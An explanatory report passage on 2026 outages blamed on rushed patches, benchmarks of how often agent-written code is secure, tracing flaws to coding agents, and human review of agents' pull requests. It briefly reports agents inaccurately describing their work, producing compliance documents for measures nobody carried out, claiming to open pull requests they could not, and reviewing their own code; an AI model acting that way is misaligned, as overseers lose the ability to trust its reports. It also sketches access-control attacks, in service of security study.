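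The FAA had been replacing its routers gradually, in a kind of staged rollout, and the government said that 68 similar devices had been installed without problems. This gave little protection, because one router was enough to cause an almost nationwide outage. Its messages could reach most of the country's control centers. Afterwards the FAA switched off the function responsible on more than 60 other Juniper devices and, as ABC News reported in *FAA halts router installation following nationwide ground stop* (2026), stopped installing new ones.

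### The banks and the NSA

Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages in the week of November 16, as did an internal communications system at the NSA. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked the outages to botched security patches, which are updates that fix known software flaws (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). AI models had been finding such flaws very quickly, and technical staff were hurrying to fix them before attackers with similar models could exploit them.

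This claim is about flaws found by AI. It doesn't imply that AI wrote or installed the patches, though it may have done some of both. An operator could have this problem even if no AI agent had ever worked on its code.

The evidence is suggestive but indirect. Warner's office probably hears things in briefings that the public doesn't, but the spokesperson was unnamed, and Forlini's report does not identify a patch or the system it broke. Warner himself spoke more generally, warning that AI was "moving faster than our ability to manage its consequences". The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame. That would be stronger evidence, since they know what happened on their own systems. But the two reports may not be independent, because Warner's staff could have learned of the patches from those same conversations.

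Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that some of the recent outages were "a consequence of a deluge of patches". He did not say which outages, and his company sells protection against the attacks that patches are meant to prevent.

Bank of America said in October that it had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. That many people must be changing a great many systems, which makes the claim more plausible but also makes coincidences more likely. At a bank that installs patches every day, almost any outage will come soon after a patch, whether or not the patch caused it.

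The causes listed in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) fit the claim less well. Goldstein, a former Pentagon official who now teaches at Vanderbilt University, writes about the failures at Microsoft, the FAA, Chase, United and the payroll company Workday. By the organizations' own accounts, none was an attack. The causes were a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. Goldstein doesn't match each cause to an organization, but none is plainly a rushed security patch. A patch can introduce a bug, so the list doesn't refute Warner's office. Still, the patch explanation should be treated as an unconfirmed report, at least until a bank or the NSA publishes an account like Microsoft's.

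Some commentators have described how AI could have led staff into the mistake. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that an AI tool can find a vulnerability in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break, and that the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Bacchelli and Bird found the same weakness in reviewers who don't know the code, and it could well be common. But Shah was describing a general pattern, and Forlini notes that it is unclear what the AI tools had told the staff, or whether anybody approved changes in bulk without checking them.

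### Why both fast and slow patching are dangerous

For years, careful operators could avoid bad patches simply by waiting. When Goldstein was chief information officer of Chicago, and later chief technology officer of a hedge fund, the usual practice was to let patches "bake in" while other organizations installed them first and discovered what they broke. Goldstein thinks operators can no longer wait. In November, after researchers used AI to help find flaws in PHP, the language behind most of the world's websites, the NSA told organizations to patch immediately or take their systems offline. Attackers were using the flaws within days.

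Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new and see what the vendor fixed. This used to take skill and time, so operators had a few weeks to test a patch safely before installing it. Models that find flaws quickly can presumably also analyze patches quickly, so operators now have less time for testing even as the number of patches has grown. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November, and Apple fixed more than 300 in one October release.

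Installing more untested patches makes an outage more likely, even if the patches are no worse than before. Suppose, for illustration, that one untested patch in a thousand causes an outage. A bank that installs 100 of them a month has about a 10% chance of at least one outage that month (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). If it installs 1,000, the chance is about 63%.

Suppose the bank's staff can properly test only 250 of the 1,000 patches. If they install the other 750 anyway, they should expect about three outages every four months. If they hold them back, the flaws stay open. If an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of exploiting any particular open flaw, the bank should expect 0.75 break-ins in the first month, 1.5 in the second and 2.25 in the third, as another 750 patches join the queue each month. Expected break-ins keep rising for as long as the queue grows, while the outage rate from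 installing untested patches stays the same. A bank can also usually recover from a bad patch in hours, but it can't undo the theft of its customers' data.

Real flaws vary widely, so a bank can do better than either policy by immediately patching the few that an outsider could reach from the internet and testing the rest. But deciding which flaws to patch immediately takes people who know how the bank's systems connect, and the same people are needed for the testing.

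Vendors also bundle their fixes, so an operator installs a few large updates from Microsoft rather than 1,100 separate patches. This saves work, but a large update is harder to test than a small one, and rolling it back because of one fault reopens all the security holes it closed, which by then are public.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Steinhauer compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects discoveries to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems, while Goldstein expects the numbers to climb as models search for more bugs. Steinhauer is probably right about old code that nobody changes, because it contains a finite number of flaws. But better models will find flaws that earlier ones missed, and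 companies are adding new code faster than ever, so the peak could be years away.

Waiting would not have prevented the Microsoft failure, because the July update had been in use on every continent for more than three months and appeared safe.

### Do the outages count for or against AI?

One response to the November outages is that software reviewed and tested by people also fails, so AI is not the issue. The first claim is well supported. People installed the device in Arkansas despite the warning of a failed attempt three weeks earlier. In 2009, before AI coding agents were in use, a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and caused an FAA outage that delayed 820 flights.

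But the second half doesn't follow. The fact that human drivers cause accidents isn't evidence that a particular self-driving car is safe. Neither the November outages nor Undo's survey provides failure rates for comparing agents' changes with people's. It also isn't clear that the outages were failures of code review. Microsoft described its load tests, but the public explanations include little about who read the July update or what they looked for. The FAA's trouble came from equipment and its configuration.

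Others draw the opposite lesson, that checks already struggling with changes made at human speed will fail when there are many more. Jeff Collins, the chief executive of the IT company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds vulnerabilities "at machine speed" while testing and deployment safeguards remain "stuck at human speed". The strain appears widespread. In a 2026 KPMG survey that Goldstein cites, 40% of American technology leaders reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in their basic IT systems, and 62% said that pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security.

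This lesson is more persuasive as a forecast than as an explanation of the November outages. If the share of changes that cause outages stays the same, ten times as many changes will cause ten times as many outages, so agents' changes would have to be ten times safer to keep the number of outages constant. But neither of the two well-explained failures came from too many changes. Microsoft's engineers tested the update on the wrong machines. The FAA had already converted 3,700 connections from copper to fiber over years, and one technician kept going with a device that would not configure properly. Only the bank and NSA outages might have happened because there were too many changes to check properly, and their causes are the least certain.

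The two well-explained failures also suggest that reading code more carefully is not enough, because both depended on how a change interacted with the rest of the system. A reviewer of the July update might have asked how the lock would behave on a machine with many cores, as the reviewer in the billing example asked about 99,999. But the reviewer could hardly have foreseen that maintenance and redirected Teams traffic would coincide on a busy morning in November. Load tests on the newest servers might have exposed the defect. A limit on how much traffic the system could send to an already overloaded server might have contained the failure, leaving some users without email but sparing the rest.

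Goldstein recommends that a person who understands the system sign off on whatever goes into production. This would help with the patches that Shah describes, where the approver sees only a recommendation. In El Dorado, though, someone on site could see that the installation was going badly. A sign-off protects a system only if the person giving it has the authority to stop the work and will not get into trouble for leaving the job unfinished a second time.

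Agents could also do some of the checking. They could run the same load test on every type of server a company owns, or try a patch against copies of hundreds of connected systems, which people rarely have time to do. Whether faster change makes critical systems less reliable therefore depends partly on how operators use the agents. An operator that uses them only to produce more changes runs a greater risk of failures than one that also uses them for testing, and the 62% figure in KPMG's survey suggests that many companies are under pressure to put producing changes ahead of testing.

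## Security tests of code written by agents

An agent can test every part of a new program and still leave it open to attack. Functional tests check that a program gives the right result in ordinary use, but security depends largely on what the program blocks.

Suppose an electricity company asks an agent for a web page where customers can see their own records. When customer 4817 logs in, the browser requests an address that ends in 4817. The agent's code looks up that number in the database and returns the customer's name, street address and bank details. The code passes all the functional tests, which log in as 4817, request record 4817 and check each field, then request a number that doesn't exist and check for an error message.

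If customer 4817 changes the last digit in the browser's address bar to 8, the code returns customer 4818's full record, because it never compares the number in the address with the customer who logged in. At 30 requests a second, a script could copy all million customers' records in a little over nine hours. Adding that one comparison fixes the flaw, and a short test can check it by logging in as 4817, requesting 4818 and requiring a refusal. But an agent that leaves out the comparison will probably omit the test too, just as the billing agent wrote no test for rollovers.

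People made this mistake long before coding agents existed. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, used to serve its error log, which could contain sensitive data, to anyone on the network without requiring a login. A functional test would have passed because the log was accurate.

### How often working code is also secure

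In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, SusVibes, from security flaws that programmers had repaired. For each task, they took the code from before the commit (a recorded set of edits) that repaired the flaw, deleted the feature containing it, and asked an agent to write that feature again from a description of what it should do. Then they ran the project's functional tests and a second set of tests for the flaw. The code from before the repair passes only the functional tests, and the repaired code passes both sets, so a solution that passes only the functional tests has probably recreated the flaw.

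SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most of the 186 tasks, all from Python projects. Its code worked in 57% of tasks but was both working and secure in only 11.8%. In one task, from the web framework Django, it wrote a password check that gave the right answers but replied faster than usual for accounts without a usable password. An attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames exist. Telling the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised that share only to 15.1%.

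Those scores are out of date. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, runs an extended SusVibes on new models, and by September 2026 the best secure score had tripled. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, LSCBench, built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability yields three tasks for the agent: writing a missing function, a whole file, and a large part of the project. The security tests then attack the running program.

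The last column of the table shows the number of secure solutions divided by the number of working ones. This is the chance that a solution is secure, given that a user has seen it work.

| Benchmark | Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 2025 | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs, April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
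| SusVibes, Endor Labs, September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs, September 2026 | Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| LSCBench, October 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |
| LSCBench with a security reminder | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 46.2% | 53% |

The April figures come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and those for Astra come from *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). The real fixes are public, so models can memorize them from training data, and Endor Labs does not count memorized solutions. Claude Opus 5 scored 32.4% for security, but would have scored 46.4%, ahead of Fable 5.1, if memorized solutions had counted.

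Both benchmarks test agents only in places where a flaw has already occurred, and LSCBench deliberately favors the difficult ones. The results therefore don't show that more than half of all the working code agents write is insecure. They also can't show whether agents or people are more careful in general. For SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues selected only features that the original programmers had got wrong, so those programmers would score zero for security.

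Results also vary widely with the choice of tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 produced working and secure code in 86.7% of attempts at 48 tasks, without being told to think about security. A method in which the model evaluates its own code reached 93.3%. An operator can't assume that a success rate of either 25% or 87% will hold for its own software.

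### The checks that agents leave out

LSCBench's results for each type of flaw are more useful to an operator than its overall score. The six models that Wu and colleagues tested wrote secure code most often, in 34% of attempts, when the risk was a memory error such as writing past the end of a list. Careful programmers routinely prevent these errors, and everything they need to do so is in the code. The models succeeded in 18% of attempts at access-control tasks, which include flaws like the one in the customer-records page, and in 0.7% of attempts (one of 144) at tasks where the risk was exposing information.

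Wu and colleagues explain this by the kind of knowledge each defense requires. The electricity company decides whether customer 4817 may see record 4818, and the request for the page didn't state that policy, which most people would consider too obvious to mention. But even a very good programmer would have to ask somebody, because a call-center employee must be able to open both records, and perhaps a landlord may open a tenant's.

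An agent can sometimes work out the policy from the surrounding code. Fable 5.1 was the only model on Endor Labs' leaderboard to rebuild the Home Assistant log securely. It read the project's login code first, noticed that files served in the old way bypassed the login, and made the log accessible only after login. A new system might not yet have a policy for an agent to find.

When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's secure score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of working solutions. Two other models gained about 16 points each, and a fourth barely improved. So the models could often write the secure version but hadn't done so without the reminder. The reminder did almost nothing for information exposure, which fits the explanation that the agents lacked a policy on who may see what, rather than the skill. An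 operator would probably gain more by writing that policy down.

Monperrus's proposal to replace human reviewers with independent agents depends on a second agent catching what the first one missed. LSCBench gives this some support, because other models solved some of the tasks that the best one failed. The best single model, Claude Fable 5, solved 25.1% of the tasks securely, while 44% were solved by at least one of the six models. But no model solved the other 56%, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether the models could recognize insecure code written by others, which is a different task from writing a secure version.

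Having people review all agent-written code is expensive. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates the cost for Fable 5.1's run on SusVibes. The model produced 156 working solutions for $672, and 67 of them were secure. Finding those 67 means checking all 156, which would cost $7,800 at half an hour each and $100 an hour. Haynes works for Endor Labs, which sells an alternative to this kind of review. The half hour is an assumption, and it is probably too low for a reviewer who doesn't know the code. The estimate still shows how quickly review becomes the main cost when code is cheap to produce.

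### Where the figure of 45% comes from

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) tested more than 100 language models on 80 small coding tasks and found that they produced unsafe code 45% of the time, averaged over all models and tasks. People who argue that AI-written code is dangerous often cite this figure. Each task was a single function with a missing part that could be written safely or unsafely, and a comment described what belonged there. For example, a model could insert a user's text directly into a database command, which lets an attacker add commands of their own, or pass the text separately as data. The instructions did not mention security.

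The 45% figure describes choices at points where Veracode knew a mistake was possible. Most lines of most programs offer no such choice, so the figure doesn't mean that 45% of AI-written code is insecure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarizes a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files labelled as AI-written in public repositories. Python files had the highest rate, with detectable weaknesses in 12.1% of them. That isn't the true rate of insecure code either, because a file can contain hundreds of safe lines and detection misses some weaknesses.

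Veracode also tested models answering a single request, whereas coding agents can read the rest of a project, run the program and revise it. The tasks covered four types of flaw, none of which was a missing access check. Veracode picked types that its own scanning software detects accurately, and used that software to grade the answers. Veracode did not test whether the code worked, though a manual check of a small sample found few answers that were safe only because they did nothing.

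The most serious gap is that Veracode did not give the 80 tasks to human programmers, so its report cannot show whether the models are worse than the people they replace. They would be no worse if experienced programmers also chose the unsafe way 45% of the time, but the result would be alarming if programmers did so 10% of the time.

Veracode sells tools for finding and fixing insecure code, so it has a reason to choose a test that models fail, though it describes its method openly enough for others to see the limits. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), which recommends several of those tools by name, reports an average pass rate of 56%, almost unchanged in a year, and 68% for GPT-5.5, the best of the new models. In October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a new ranking with Claude and GPT-6 at the top and slow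 progress overall. The larger gains on SusVibes suggest that the slow progress is partly due to the design of Veracode's test, which gives a model no project to study and no chance to check its work.

### Tracing published flaws back to an agent

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for flaws in released software instead of using test tasks. It scanned 46,831 security advisories (public notices of flaws) from May 2025 to March 24, 2026. It attributed 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code and rated 43 of them high or critical in severity.

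To attribute a flaw, the radar starts from the commit that fixed it, uses the project's history to find the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines, and checks that commit for a trace of an AI tool, such as a line crediting Claude Code as co-author. A language model then judges whether that commit really caused the flaw. The radar could trace only 24% of advisories to a fix, and the method also fails when a programmer turns off or deletes the credit line. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) adds that such labels are self-declared and that a tool's name can also be a person's name.

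The figure of 78 is a minimum, so it would be a mistake to divide it by 46,831 and conclude that AI causes 0.2% of vulnerabilities, as Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech explained in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that seems to have been largely vibe-coded. It had more than 300 advisories, but the researchers could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 because most traces of AI were gone.

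The monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Agents may have been writing worse code or more of it, more tools may have been adding credit lines to their code, or people may have been looking harder for vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* reports that the number of published vulnerabilities of all kinds has grown steadily since 2017 and began to grow faster in October 2022. Despite the radar's name, a credit line doesn't show that the code was vibe-coded, since a person may have read it carefully before merging it.

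Some entries describe the missing checks precisely. OpenClaw's owner can restrict it to messages from people on an approved list. In the plugin for the chat service Feishu, the code compared the list with the sender's display name as well as the permanent ID. Anyone can change their display name, so an attacker could get in by setting theirs to an approved person's ID. In the plugin for Synology Chat, an empty list allowed messages from everyone. Both plugins would pass a test in which an approved person sends a message and gets an answer. The radar traced both flaws to commits made with Claude Code.

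The radar lists published flaws but does not record whether anyone has used them to break in. Zhao and colleagues cite reports that attackers have exploited broken logins in other vibe-coded software. Well-documented cases are scarce, partly because companies that lose customer data rarely publish the faulty code or say who wrote it.

### Agents that find and repair flaws

By November 2026, AI models were finding real flaws in widely used software so quickly that rushed patches for them were a suspected cause of the bank outages. The lawyer Kemper's argument in *When the Vibes Are Off* (September 2025) that secure software requires manual review is partly out of date, because it assumed that prompting an AI cannot find the vulnerabilities in code.

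Agents also repair flaws. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot introduced a weakness into the networking tool hysteria2 that could have let an attacker run commands, and that Copilot later helped write the commit that removed it. On SusVibes, Fable 5.1 rebuilt a routine of about 300 lines that strips dangerous code from web pages. Its version avoided the original flaw and added a protection that the maintainers' repair lacked.

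These abilities make the poor benchmark scores less worrying, because the benchmarks mostly measure a first attempt. Before anyone merges the code, an operator can have one agent write the customer-records page and a different one attack it by logging in as one customer and requesting other customers' records. Attackers can run the same test, so an operator that skips it is worse off than before agents could do this.

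Kemper's other warning, about "vibe compliance", has held up better. Operators in many industries have to assess the security risks of their software and document what they did about them. An agent can write those documents in minutes, and they can look complete even if nobody carried out the measures they describe. An attacking agent's report is better evidence if it includes the requests it sent and the replies it received, because someone else can repeat the requests.

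### What a fair comparison would need

None of this establishes whether agents write less secure code than people do. Comparing code in public repositories won't settle it either. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* notes that AI-written and human-written lines are mixed there, often without labels, and *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that studies of repository code miss every error that somebody caught before committing. Programmers also choose which jobs to give an agent. If they write the login system themselves and give the agent the color scheme, the agent's code will look more secure because its task was less risky.

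A convincing experiment would randomly assign a company's ordinary feature requests to a programmer, an agent, or an agent whose work a programmer reviews. All the code would go through the company's usual tests. Security testers would then attack each piece without knowing how it was produced, and the researchers would count serious flaws per working feature.

The experiment would have to be large because serious flaws are rare in ordinary work. If 1% of the programmers' features and 2% of the agents' features had a serious flaw, researchers would need roughly 2,300 features from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large bank routinely makes that many changes, but it would have to give its security testers unreviewed agent code. It could do so safely on a copy of its systems filled with invented customer data.

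## How people review agents' code on GitHub

One group in that experiment would be agents' work that a programmer had reviewed. For now, most of the evidence on how people review such work comes from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code and discuss pull requests in public.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) presents a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) had opened on GitHub by August 1, 2025. For 33,596 of them, from projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), the dataset also includes comments, reviewers' verdicts and the edits. Studies of how people respond to agents mostly use this smaller set.

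The dataset has large gaps. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that it identifies agents by their account names, labels added by their platforms and commit records. An agent's work can pass for human work if a programmer submits it under their own name. Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests and Claude Code only 459, so an average over the whole set mostly describes Codex in mid-2025. The dataset contains no private code from banks or power companies. GitHub records what people write and click, but not how long they look at the code.

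### Who reviews agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61% of the 33,596 pull requests. Only agents had commented on another 23%, so about 84% had no visible human participation.

The 16% is best treated as a minimum for the share of changes reviewed, because Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had silently approved it. A maintainer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting, so some of the other 84% may also have been read.

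The median Codex pull request took 0.02 hours, or about 72 seconds, from opening to merging or closing, according to *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026). At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer could read six lines in that time. Hardly anyone can have reviewed these changes properly on GitHub, but a developer may have read them inside Codex before opening the pull request. With Copilot, a maintainer assigns the agent an issue (a bug report or a request) and it opens the pull request itself, so GitHub is probably where most people first see its code. The median Copilot pull request took 13 hours, and projects merged 43% of them, compared with 83% for Codex. Codex dominates the dataset, but it is the agent whose review GitHub's records cover least.

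Human-written code also gets little human review. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Among pull requests that had a review, people reviewed without any agent in 25% of the human-written ones but only 8% of the agent-written ones. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Someone could write such an instruction after reading every line or after seeing only that a test had failed. The other comments are also weak evidence of careful review, because they include remarks like "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

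### How agents and people compare as reviewers

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Each conversation begins with a comment on particular lines of a change. When the reviewers were people, conversations averaged 1.76 comments on human-written code and 11.8% more on agent-written code. Some of the extra comments were wasted. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move some changes to a separate pull request, and the reviewer later discovered that the agent couldn't open one.

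Reviewers can also suggest replacement lines of code, which the author can accept with a click. Authors adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 suggestions from people and 16.6% of the 88,011 from agents, or about 14,500 from each. Authors did not adopt about 73,000 of the agents' suggestions.

A suggestion that isn't adopted may still be useful. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted suggestions that had drawn a reply. The agent's code was wrong in 29% of them, but in another 24% the author fixed the problem a different way. Authors adopted people's suggestions most often, 76% of the time, when they shared knowledge of the project, such as the new name of a class. Agents made too few suggestions of this kind for a comparison.

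Adopted suggestions from agents also made code slightly longer and more complex. Cyclomatic complexity, a common measure, counts the independent routes through a program, so each new "if" adds one. The average adopted suggestion from an agent raised a file's total by 0.044, while the average one from a person lowered it by 0.063. The increase from agents is small, roughly one extra route for every 23 adopted suggestions, and is sometimes useful, since adding a missing safety check also adds a route.

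Review agents also produce a lot of noise. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 45% of the 281 pull requests that only review agents had commented on, compared with 68% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. They also searched the agents' comments for keywords about serious problems, such as crashes and security holes. In 60% of the 98 pull requests that projects closed without merging, no more than 30% of the comments contained such keywords.

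Chowdhury and colleagues did not show that noise caused the failures, because they did not measure the noise in pull requests that succeeded. People may also not comment on changes they don't want. GitHub's security scanner, a narrower tool than a general review agent, was the most frequent bot, appearing in 36 of the 98.

Review agents have also improved a lot since then. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source software, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed, and asked agents to review them. With Claude Opus 5, an agent's five most serious comments included the known bug in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 five months earlier. For bugs the projects discovered only after merging, the figure was 64.2%. This is strong evidence for using review agents, because those bugs had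 got past whatever review the projects did.

The score doesn't penalize false alarms, though. Results were also up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often depended on knowing the rest of the system. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment on this difficulty, using bugs that broke rules specific to a profession. One program ordered aircraft maintenance only when both the flying hours and the number of flights had reached their limits, although either should have been enough. The AI reviewers' detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the rule was evident from the code.

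Review by an agent is also less of a check when the same agent wrote the code. Zhong and colleagues collected 928 conversations in which agents reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

### What makes reviewers trust a change

Reviewers usually read a pull request's description before its code, and the agent writes both. Watanabe and colleagues found that Codex used more headings and lists in its descriptions than the other agents and that reviewers dealt with its pull requests fastest. But Codex also made smaller changes, and five agents are too few to separate the effect of layout from that of size or quality.

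A description's accuracy probably matters more. In a study by Gong and others that Duma and colleagues summarize, projects were slower and less likely to merge pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the code. Reviewers evidently notice some mismatches, but *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people may accept a detailed, authoritative description without checking it, though this is a prediction about a proposed system. Yang and colleagues found cases in which review agents also relied on misleading descriptions, so using agents doesn't reliably solve the problem. Even an accurate description can misdirect a reviewer, as "fix for replaced meters" could in the billing example.

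For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough. For human-written changes, the most common answer was tests of the risky behavior (41%, against 24% for AI-written changes). For AI-written changes, it was working through the critical cases themselves (55%, against 29% for human-written changes). Relying less on tests makes sense if the agent that misunderstood the problem also wrote them, as in the billing example.

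The respondents also said they were stricter with AI. If they thought part of a change was probably fine but couldn't verify it in time, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human-written one. About 29% would stop reviewing an AI-written change because nobody clearly owned it, twice the share for human-written changes. One respondent explained that a reviewer can usually discuss the code with a human author.

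*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports similar reluctance even when a change has passed its automated tests. The gap between AI and human changes was largest for refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. For these changes, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version without further explanation, and 21 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and asked specifically for a human explanation, which probably exaggerated the difference.

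These are answers to questionnaires, and people may be less careful at work than they report. Working through every critical case is also the slowest way to get evidence.

### How much code a team can read

Suppose ten engineers each write 300 lines of code a day and review 300 lines an hour. Reviewing the day's 3,000 lines takes ten hours, or one hour each. If agents multiply the output by ten, reviewing it takes 100 hours, which is more than the 80 hours the whole team works in a day.

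Planning reviews by lines per hour goes back to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s, in which a small group with assigned roles went through code together. A more recent experiment, in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), gives a rough check on the figure of 300 lines an hour. The researchers recorded developers for just over 50 hours as they completed 72 reviews of programs averaging about 250 lines, which is around 350 lines an hour if the developers reviewed each program about equally often. The researchers had chosen short programs that needed no specialist knowledge, so someone reviewing an unfamiliar billing system would probably be slower, perhaps by half.

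| Lines written per day | What people read | Reading speed (lines an hour) | Review time per engineer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Everything | 300 | 1 hour |
| 12,000 | Everything | 300 | 4 hours |
| 30,000 | Everything | 300 | 10 hours |
| 30,000 | Everything | 150 | 20 hours |
| 30,000 | The riskiest fifth | 300 | 2 hours |
| 30,000 | The riskiest fifth | 150 | 4 hours |

If engineers can spend half the day reviewing, they can read about four times their old output. Requiring two reviewers, as Amazon reportedly did for 335 retail systems, doubles every figure in the last column. Lines are a crude measure of review work, since a thousand lines of sample data may need only a glance, while five lines of meter arithmetic could need an hour. Risky changes can also be hard to pick out, as the billing fix was, which complicates reading only the riskiest fifth, even though that amount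 looks manageable.

Using agents as reviewers may not save people much time either. For a third of the reviews, Tufano and colleagues gave the developers a list that correctly identified every planted problem and told them an AI had written it. These reviews took as long as those done without a list, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

If a team receives 100 hours of review work each day and has only 40 hours for it, the backlog grows by 60 hours a day and reaches 300 hours after one working week. Few managers would tolerate that for long, so unless the agents produce less code, the reviewers will have to work faster. To clear each day's 30,000 lines in 40 hours, they would have to approve 750 lines an hour, two and a half times as fast as they can read them. Volunteer maintainers have even less time, and little control over how many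 pull requests strangers' agents send them.

### Automation bias and fading attention

Even a reviewer with enough time may stop checking carefully because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem with automating most of a job and leaving a person to watch for faults. People are bad at watching for rare events, and without practice they lose the skills they need to step in. Reviewing good agents' code is similar, because most changes are fine and a reviewer who no longer writes the code gradually knows less about it.

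*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests in AIDev. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing backlog. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

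Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But the companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and if the agents' code improved, that could also have led to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, but each reviewer's experience grows as time passes. The dataset also doesn't show how many bugs the reviewers let through. The findings are a good reason to worry that reviewers' attention fades, but they don't establish that it does.

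Controlled experiments can do better, because the researchers know where the mistakes are. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems. Each developer reviewed one program from scratch, one starting from a review by ChatGPT, and one starting from the complete list of problems. With ChatGPT's review, they kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it had pointed to. They reported a larger number of minor problems than when they started from scratch, but not a larger number of serious ones. A current agent would write a better first review, but if people mostly look where it points, they will find few of the problems it misses.

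*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision. The revision was either correct or incorrect, and was labelled as the work of a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect. This is hard to reconcile with the strictness that reviewers claimed in the survey by Rahman and colleagues. Perhaps people are stricter when they see a whole pull request with no human author to question, or perhaps they overestimate their own caution.

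Neither experiment tested Bainbridge's problem directly. A direct test would give reviewers weeks of mostly good changes from an agent, with an occasional planted defect, to see whether they catch fewer defects over time.

### When an approval stops being a review

GitHub can block a merge until somebody approves it, but that person can approve the change without reading it. Mandatory approval still prevents an agent from merging code by itself and records who approved the merge. A reviewer reading 750 lines an hour may notice an obvious mistake, but has no time to work through the critical cases, which most respondents in the survey wanted to do before trusting AI-written code.

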